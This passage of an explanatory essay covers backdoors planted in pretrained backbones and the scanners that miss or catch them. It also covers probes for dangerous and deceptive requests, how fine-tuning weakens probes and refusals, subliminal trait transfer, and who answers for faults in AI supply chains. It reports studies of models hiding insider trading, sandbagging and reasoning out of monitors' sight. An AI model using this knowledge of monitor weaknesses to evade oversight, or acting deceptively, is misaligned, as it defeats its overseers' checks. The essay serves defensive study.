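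Some backdoors reach the product less reliably. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) tested backbones from five published attacks. When the head was trained on clean data, attack success (the share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class) was above 96% for three attacks and 63.8% for a fourth. For the fifth, BadCLIP, it was 11.7%, barely above the 10.2% measured without any attack, and it reached 98.3% only when 1% of the head's training data also contained triggers. A different group later measured over 99% for BadCLIP in another set-up, so the result depends heavily on how the developer builds the product.

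### What a scan of the finished product can miss

A company worried about backdoors might run a scanner on its finished classifier. For each label, a typical scanner searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, the scanner reports a possible backdoor.

Feng and colleagues tested two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on three classifiers they had trained on the same backdoored backbone. The attacker's target was a picture of the digit one from a collection of house numbers. Only one of the classifiers had "one" among its labels.

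| What the classifier recognises | Is the target among its labels? | Neural Cleanse score (alarm above 2) | ABS score (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners caught the backdoor in the house-number classifier but missed it in the other two, although all three shared a backbone. A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the product scanned, not its backbone. If the company scans its tumour detector and finds nothing, it can't assure another company that the backbone is safe for grading skin lesions. It also has to scan again whenever it adds a label or builds another product.

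Even the successful detection is modest evidence that scanners work, because it involved a single backbone and the Neural Cleanse score was only just above the threshold. Jia and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse and another detector, MNTD, missed the backdoored classifiers in their tests.

The two products may have passed because the trigger did them little harm. Feng and colleagues don't report attack success for them, but elsewhere in the paper they report 99.9% attack success on the same animals and vehicles, for a backbone whose target was also a digit one. If that is typical, a backdoor aimed at someone else's product could still make the tumour detector give the same answer for every marked tile.

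### Scanning the backbone directly

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, needs neither a head nor labels. It looks for the feature that makes the attack work, which is that one small pattern gives very different images nearly the same representation. The scanner adds a pattern t to a batch of images and adjusts it to solve this problem:

minimise the size of t, subject to: average cosine similarity of f(x with t) and f(x′ with t) > 0.99

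Here x and x′ are any two images in the batch. A clean backbone gives different images different embeddings, so only a large pattern can make all the embeddings similar. In a backdoored backbone, the search should find a small pattern that works like the trigger. DECREE flags the backbone if the pattern is less than about a tenth the size of the largest possible image, by DECREE's measure of size.

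In a test, DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored backbones and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. It also worked with images from a different collection when the original training data weren't available. A downstream developer who has the backbone's weights could therefore run it before training any head.

The false alarms matter more if backdoors are rare. Suppose one public backbone in 1,000 has a backdoor. At the same error rates, scanning 1,000 backbones would raise about 19 alarms, 18 of them false. An alarm would be a reason to investigate, but not to accuse the upstream developer.

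DECREE is also built for one kind of trigger, a fixed patch that works on any image. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the trigger is spread over the whole image or the attack is stealthier. Hou and colleagues explain that DECREE relies on triggered images forming a tight, separate cluster. Newer attacks place triggered images among ordinary images of the target class, and DECREE missed one such attack in Hou and colleagues' tests.

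### Checking each input

Newer methods look for triggered inputs while the product is running. They could stop a marked tile from receiving an automatic answer, but they don't show whether the backbone is clean.

DeDe, a method from Hou and colleagues, trains a decoder network to rebuild an image from its representation and a few small pieces of the original. If the backbone has given a marked tumour tile the representation of normal tissue, the rebuilt tile should look noticeably different from the real one. DeDe flags an image when this difference exceeds 1.5 times the average in training.

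Across the five attacks, DeDe caught 85–100% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0–15% of clean ones. These figures are for a decoder trained on images from the collection the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, which a downstream developer often doesn't have. With images from an unrelated collection, the results were similar for four attacks, but the detection rate for BadCLIP fell to 72% and the false alarm rate rose to 28%.

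*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method for detecting triggered images that needs only the backbone and the image being checked. It covers more and more of the image with blank patches and records the backbone's representation at each step. For an ordinary image, the representation changes gradually. For a triggered one, it hardly changes while the trigger still works, then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The method groups the recorded representations by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one group.

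BackdoorIDS caught 83–97% of triggered images across five combinations of attack and backbone, but it also flagged 17–28% of clean images. Huang and colleagues retested DeDe with unrelated training images, and its detection rate ranged from 7% to 89%. The lowest rate was for a trigger spread across whole photographs in a system that writes captions. DeDe did much better in its original tests, so a company shouldn't assume that a published detection rate will hold for its own images.

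False alarms would be a serious problem for the tumour detector. On a slide with 10,000 clean tiles, a 17% false-alarm rate would produce 1,700 false alarms, and most slides probably contain no trigger. Checking the slide would also take over half an hour on one graphics processor, at the speed of about 0.2 seconds per image that BackdoorIDS reached with CLIP backbones. Huang and colleagues report that another setting brings false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggered images than the rival methods. The company would have to confirm this on tissue, because Huang and colleagues tested on photographs, house numbers and traffic signs.

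### Cleaning a suspicious backbone

The company could try to remove any backdoor without first looking for one. The main method is distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to imitate the old one on clean images. The trigger never appears in these images, so the student should learn the useful behaviour without the backdoor.

Distillation only partly removes a backdoor from a pretrained encoder. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), it lowered the share of triggered images that produced the attacker's answer from 80.87% to 27.51%, and lowered accuracy by 6.35%. The best results came from fine-tuning the original encoder on clean data before distilling it, and from giving the student network some training of its own first.

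A related method, MIMIC, starts from a student with random weights, so the student can inherit only what it learns by imitation. The method gives more weight to copying the layers that seem to hold most of the useful information. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that MIMIC needs less than 5% of the clean data and outperforms seven other cleaning methods. The paper also reports that the patterns DECREE finds are good enough to identify a backdoored backbone but not to remove the backdoor fully.

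Research on language models has found a similar gap between detecting a backdoor and removing it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor. Certain trigger words make the model continue an English text in French or German. The study found many internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Removing certain features elsewhere in the network lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. An engineer who removes the part of a backbone that responds to a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

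Cleaning also leaves the company with a new backbone that is partly its own work, as full fine-tuning does. The company then has to retrain the head and repeat its end-to-end tests, which is extra work that attack rates don't measure.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

All these detectors look for traces that known attacks leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a backdoor doesn't have to leave any trace.

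They imagine a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

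The theorem has different versions for different kinds of access:

- **Queries only.** A dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A client who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.
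- **Full access to the weights and training data.** The proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, and the assumption is that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random units, and the assumption is that sparse PCA or planted clique is hard. These last two problems involve finding a faint pattern that someone has hidden in random data.

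If digital signatures are secure, the company can't rule out a backdoor by querying a backbone through an API, however many queries it makes. The theorem is less discouraging if the company has the weights, because nobody has proved that backdoors in vision transformers can be undetectable even to someone with the weights. But the lack of a proof doesn't mean that these backdoors can be detected.

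The model with random Fourier features is structured much like the tumour detector. A fixed first stage turns the input into features, and training adjusts a linear model on top. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that determine the first stage.

Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could use it to produce a backdoored one. No efficient test could distinguish the two, but a small change to any input could alter the backdoored classifier's answer. They suggest defences that don't require detecting the backdoor, such as verifying the training process, including how the trainer chose random numbers. Adding noise to each input can also disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Further training isn't a reliable defence, because the backdoors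 based on signatures can survive it.

The result could matter for the legal defence that nobody could have discovered a defect, but it applies only to particular constructions. A company that skipped a scan for ordinary patches couldn't use the theorem to show that the scan would have failed.

### Do the results of 2026 change the theorem?

The theorem assumes that certain problems are hard, and faster algorithms for some related problems appeared in 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The query-only version of the theorem holds as long as at least one signature scheme is secure, and NIST's standards include a signature scheme.

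The backdoor proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. The backdoor proof relies on unstructured lattices, so the new attack doesn't seem to affect it, though this is an inference because the statement doesn't discuss backdoors.

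OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. CIRG mentions "slightly subexponential-time" attacks on structured lattices that use this result. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, and doesn't claim that the attack is practical. Only a polynomial-time algorithm would contradict the theorem's assumptions, and a subexponential one can still be far slower than that. None of these announcements concerns planted clique or sparse PCA.

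*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) describes a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of some training examples. The model has to learn from examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

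This is of limited help to the tumour detector's maker. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a company usually lacks until after an attack. Kaneko's result is also about working out the rule behind a known backdoor, not detecting one. It doesn't cover a dishonest upstream developer, who can set the weights and random numbers directly, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions.

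### How real the risk is

Nearly all the attack rates above come from backbones that researchers backdoored themselves. Feng and colleagues had to build or reproduce theirs because few backdoored backbones were public. These rates show what an attacker could do, but none of the studies estimates how many of the backbones people download contain a backdoor.

Gaperon shows that a backdoor can work in a released model, with a success rate of up to 99%, but its makers planted it for research. Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on Apertus, another family of released language models. Its training text includes 50 planted conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. The released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, possibly because there were so few examples.

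Han, Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering 300 examples in a collection of 3 million was enough to plant a backdoor. Many backbones learn from images gathered from the web, so an upstream developer could release a backdoored backbone without knowing it. An attacker could also download a clean backbone, add a backdoor and publish the altered copy.

An attack through a backdoored backbone succeeds only if the backdoor affects an answer the product gives and someone gets the trigger into the input. Jia and colleagues found that attack success rates ranged from 0.23% to 99.73% depending on which picture of a truck represented the target class, so even an attacker who knows the product's task can fail. In a hospital, the attacker would need to mark a slide or alter a scan to add the trigger, and a person with that access might find it easier to change the report. The risk is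 probably greater for a filter that checks images uploaded by the public, because the attacker can upload an image containing the trigger.

For the tumour detector, the company can reduce the risk with little effort. It can download the backbone from the original publisher and compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. This detects an altered copy, but not a backdoor already in the original. Running DECREE before training the head adds some protection against simple triggers. The company should also record which backbone file each product uses, so that it can warn the affected hospitals if somebody later finds a backdoor in that file.

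## Safety probes and adapters on language models

A record of the exact backbone file is even more useful when the small part is a safety measure, because a change to the backbone can disable that measure without anyone noticing. Suppose the company also sells hospitals a chat assistant that answers staff questions about pathology. It downloads an open language model, and an engineer trains a probe on the model's activations to flag dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a poison. The company then trains an adapter on several thousand harmless questions and answers, and the adapter changes the backbone that the probe depends on.

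### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token at every layer. These vectors are its activations. The engineer collects dangerous and harmless requests, runs the model on them, saves the activations from one layer and fits a linear classifier. For a request of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, a simple probe computes

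s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

and flags the request if s exceeds a threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

Deception is harder to label than danger, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used the model's instructions as the label, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. An engineer tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserts the same factual sentence as its answer in both cases. The classifier learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations. Leaving out the last five tokens stops it from learning whether the finished sentence is true.

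The resulting probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on richer scenarios, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. These AUCs measure how well the probe ranks a model's answers in particular test sets. The probe learned to distinguish being told to deceive from being told to be honest, and only further tests can show whether it can detect other kinds of deception.

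Natarajan and colleagues ran such tests on ten datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, and the same recipe averaged an AUC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On a set of lies told under pressure, it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

The change of model may explain part of the drop. But the activations did contain useful information, because probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though perhaps partly by exploiting quirks of each dataset. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the wordings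 after seeing the results.

Broader training data can make a probe work in more cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies that flatter the user. They also did poorly when the model was instructed to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instructions. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each.

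### Danger or phrasing?

A probe for dangerous requests can score well by recognising only how people usually phrase them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *False Sense of Security* by training probes on harmless instructions and one of two collections of malicious requests, using seven language models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but between 0% and 43.4% accurate on two other collections of dangerous requests.

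The researchers then replaced the dangerous content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these requests. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes passed 83–100% of them. Single alarming words could also mislead the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing them, such as how to kill a Python process.

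These probes probably had little chance of doing better with their training data. If nearly all the requests with a certain phrasing are dangerous, training gives a classifier little basis for separating phrasing from danger, just as the tumour detector can't separate dark stain from crowded nuclei if they always occur together. The test was also harsh, because Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one malicious collection and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

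*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes on three open models with a wider mix of data, drawn from 13 benchmarks. David and Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On two harder datasets, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.80. Adding a short instruction to classify the request, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction, raised both scores to about 0.90.

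The average gain across datasets was smaller, at 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen. Asking the model to label requests "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, therefore don't claim that their probes detect real harmfulness.

### Google's probes for Gemini

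In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks. But they trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

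A probe that averages over tokens fails badly on such prompts. Suppose a dangerous request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest score instead solves this problem, but a long harmless prompt then has more chances to produce one high score. The researchers selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

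| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using highest scores | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

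The linear probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts, but a developer who tested it only on those would have reported a figure that was almost completely wrong for long prompts. Overall, the selected probe classified requests nearly as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as with the scans for backdoors. If 100 out of a million coding requests were attacks, the selected probe, at its error rates for short prompts, would catch about 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

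### What laboratories run

Google has deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines that classifier's judgment with a probe's. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation, and its testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the system.

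Anthropic's linear probe doesn't make the final decision, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Kramár and colleagues likewise present probes as a complement to other classifiers and acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that a cheap first stage could cut monitoring costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance, but didn't test attacks aimed directly at the probe.

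*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that both companies' systems look for misuse by users, not misconduct by the model. Demand for monitoring the model itself is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

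Google and Anthropic train both the backbone and the probe, so they know when the backbone changes. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know which changes affect its probe.

### Why a probe's validation expires

A test of a probe shows how well its weights w work with the activations of one particular model. Updating the model changes the activations that the same request produces. Suppose the activations for dangerous and harmless requests differ by 2 units along the direction of w. If fine-tuning rotates that difference by 60 degrees without changing its length, the probe measures only 1 unit of it, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and so separates the requests less well.

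Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

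Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in 1.9% of cases and made no probe unusable. Low-rank adapters caused large drops in 43% of cases, and training an adapter on a quantized model caused them in 54%. Both made about one probe in seven unusable. Across all updates, large drops affected 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes related to refusals.

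A small drop in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. For harmful requests, the median drop in AUC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests that the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. A stale probe still scores every request, so the company would have to retest it to discover the problem.

To revalidate the assistant's probe, the engineer has to run labelled requests through the updated model, recompute the error rates and probably choose a new threshold. The requests should include long prompts, multi-turn conversations and harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A deception probe needs more work because the updated model gives different answers, which someone has to collect and label.

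The probe itself is often easy to repair. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was mostly still there but represented differently. Another repair takes less work and needs no labels. The engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations z to approximations of the old ones. The old probe then takes Az as input instead of z.

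This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, which is a lenient standard, but probes for private information returned to AUCs of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The company must keep a copy of the old model to use this method, and only a test on labelled data can confirm that a repair has worked. Duan could also predict fairly well which probes would fail, but recommends using the predictions only to decide which probes to test first.

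If the company replaces the backbone with an entirely different model, the probe's old weights may not fit, because the new activations can have a different length. Bakker and Louizos (2026) propose a solution in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They run a fixed set of several hundred example texts, called anchors, through both models. For each new text, the probe takes as input a list of the text's angular distances from the anchors. This list has the same length in every model.

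In one test, such probes detected unsafe exchanges with an average AUC of 0.949 on the model that supplied their training data and 0.864 on a different model. In another test, the averages were 0.875 and 0.836. But transferred probes sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily detect the same property in the new model, so the company would still need to test a transferred probe.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

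The backbone's behaviour also depends on the small part. Upstream developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and test whether they do, but the company's adapter can weaken that behaviour even if its training examples contain nothing dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful data.

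The effect can be very large in more recent models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests of three language models that accept audio, using four harmless datasets for fine-tuning. The success rate of attempts to get dangerous answers rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The worst result came from harmless examples that the researchers chose because they were close to harmful ones. The company wouldn't select examples this way, but questions about toxins or overdoses could be close to harmful ones by accident.

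*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, so thousands of examples in which the assistant starts answering immediately could undo it. Safe behaviour may also depend on a small share of the weights, which an adapter can change by accident. The similarity between the new data and the safety training data also matters.

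These explanations suggest different remedies. If certain examples cause most of the damage, the company can score its training data and remove the riskiest examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that found such examples by comparing their representations, or their effects on the weights, with those of harmful data. Duan cites other methods that restrict the adapter so that it leaves the layers or directions associated with refusal unchanged.

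Further training may restore only part of the lost behaviour. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behaviour from a narrow dataset was then trained on harmless data. The misalignment score of its answer to one prompt fell from 95 to 55, but the new answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. This single answer doesn't show how well the remedy works on average.

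One adapter could weaken the hospital assistant's refusals and also make the probe for dangerous requests less accurate. The two safeguards may therefore not be independent, though the company might count them as if they were. Duan measured the probes but not the models' answers, so the study doesn't show how often one adapter damages both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the adapter's training data may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 on an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student sometimes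 became much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on the adapter's rank, the number of columns in the matrix B. In one experiment with an open Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256. These tests used the same opening instructions as training. When the rank-32 student was tested without those instructions, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

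Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in random initialization, training data order, or size. Using a teacher with a different backbone therefore doesn't rule out transfer.

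The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on data unrelated to counting, and that backdoors can pass from teacher to student similarly. If the company generates its pathology questions and answers with another copy of its base model, a person could read them all and miss an unwanted trait. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this transfer would often fail, but the company can't confirm that by reading the data.

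### Testing the finished assistant

Suppose the upstream developer has tested the original model's refusals, the engineer has tested the probe on that model, and the company has checked that the adapter gives good answers about pathology. All three tests could be accurate, but none covers the modified backbone with the probe attached, so the assistant could still answer dangerous requests that its probe misses.

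Somebody has to test the backbone and adapter together, with dangerous requests as well as ordinary ones, and repeat the test whenever either changes. A company that offers ten adapters on one backbone has ten combinations to test. The upstream developer usually can't run these tests because it doesn't have the adapters. The company may not have a good collection of dangerous requests or the expertise to judge the answers.

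## Responsibility for a part one did not make

Suppose nobody tests the hospital assistant's backbone, adapter and probe together, and somebody is harmed. The upstream developer says it never saw the assistant, and the company says it never saw how the developer trained the backbone. Both are telling the truth, but whether that excuses them depends on what people mean by "responsible".

### Five senses of responsibility

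The tumour detector offers a simpler case. A hospital's scanner gives its tiles a blue tint, the backbone mixes the tint into a coordinate that the head uses, and the detector misses a patient's tumour. Someone who asks who is responsible could be asking any of five questions:

- Who helped to cause the miss? This is causal responsibility, and it covers the upstream developer, the company, the hospital and even the maker of the scanner.
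- Whose job was it to prevent the miss? This is responsibility of role. A company that sells a cancer detector has a duty to test it, even if the detector never fails.
- Who did something wrong and has no good excuse? This is blameworthiness.
- Who has to explain the miss and put it right? This is accountability.
- Who has to pay compensation or accept a penalty under the law? This is legal liability.

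According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of these senses, but people often overlook the others because they confuse responsibility with liability.

The answers can differ for a single event. The scanner's maker helped cause the miss but probably did nothing wrong. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the company isn't to blame either, but it should still explain what happened, warn other hospitals and correct the product.

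Accountability also requires somebody to answer to. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats it as an arrangement in which one party explains its conduct to a forum, which judges the explanation and may impose consequences. For the detector, the forum might be a regulator, the hospital or the patient, and each would want a different explanation.

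### Many hands

People tend to excuse someone who couldn't have influenced an outcome or couldn't have known that their actions would lead to it. When many people contribute to an outcome, each may have one of these excuses. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the results.

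Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four barriers for machine learning and argues that society is as vulnerable as before, with more at stake. Cobbe and colleagues add that the people involved now often work for separate organisations, none of which controls the whole supply chain.

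Thompson argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that individuals have fewer excuses than the problem suggests. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, a missed tumour has many causes, but it is probably possible to identify who decided to test on only one make of scanner.

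Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them, even without knowing who will commit them or how. Pathology researchers have published evidence that backbones record which hospital a slide came from. The company may not have known about the blue tint, but it should have expected that some scanner would cause trouble.

The harm can still exceed what the individuals deserve blame for. Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch for weaknesses in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows who must answer if those weaknesses aren't corrected. An inquiry that avoids naming people makes this harder. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that "information was not shared", and reformers couldn't tell from this whose job they needed to change.

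### What each organisation can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but even this knowledge is incomplete. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and the customers often don't know how the developer trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably.

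This is a conceptual analysis, not a measurement, and it mainly concerns models that customers use through an API. The company in the example downloaded its backbone, so it can run tests that an API customer can't. But it doesn't know which hospitals supplied the training slides.

A company that rents a language model and the model's developer can each add background instructions that the other doesn't see. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups. The models showed more bias in their descriptions of people when the demographic information was in these background instructions than when it was in the user's message.

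Engineers may also decide that what happens outside their own part isn't their concern. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged possible harms but regarded addressing them as someone else's job. One, working far upstream, imagined making machines that make pipe. If a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, the engineer saw no way to prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another engineer assembled translation demos from existing models and thought the client who deployed them had the final responsibility.

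Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. A readable head on a frozen backbone is modular in this sense. One interviewee, a student building cancer-detection software, didn't know how the X-ray machine had produced the images and so couldn't judge the limits of the dataset. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have solved this, because the student was poorly placed to interpret it.

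The researchers found their interviewees partly through contacts and recommendations, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. Some interviewees did act on their concerns. One team gave a project to track garment workers such low priority that the client withdrew. But many interviewees, like the commission, used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently.

Information also becomes less accurate as organisations pass it on. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, consider a developer who must explain a decision but can't examine the upstream models. Each organisation supplies a local linear explanation of its own model, which is a list of how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The last developer combines these by multiplication, using the chain rule from calculus. Each explanation contains some error because its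 author estimates it from a limited number of queries. For a chain of d models, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

Cᵈ⁻¹e + K(1 + C + C² + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

where e is the error in the explanation furthest upstream. C depends on how strongly the models amplify changes and on the size of the estimation errors, and K is another constant. With e = 1, C = 2 and K = 1, the limit is 3 for two models and 15 for four. It grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C is greater than 1.

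In simulations with small networks and artificial data, the combined explanations also became less accurate as chains grew longer or wider. A person who followed such an explanation to reverse a decision would have changed more than necessary.

The tumour detector is a chain of two models. Its linear head adds no estimation error, because the weights exactly explain how the sum s depends on z. All the error comes from explaining the backbone, so even a perfectly readable head can't make the combined explanation reliable.

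### Holding the upstream developer responsible

The case for the upstream developer has three premises:

1. Only the upstream developer has the training data and knows how it trained the backbone.
2. It can correct a fault once for every product built on the backbone.
3. Whoever can most easily find and correct a fault should answer for it.

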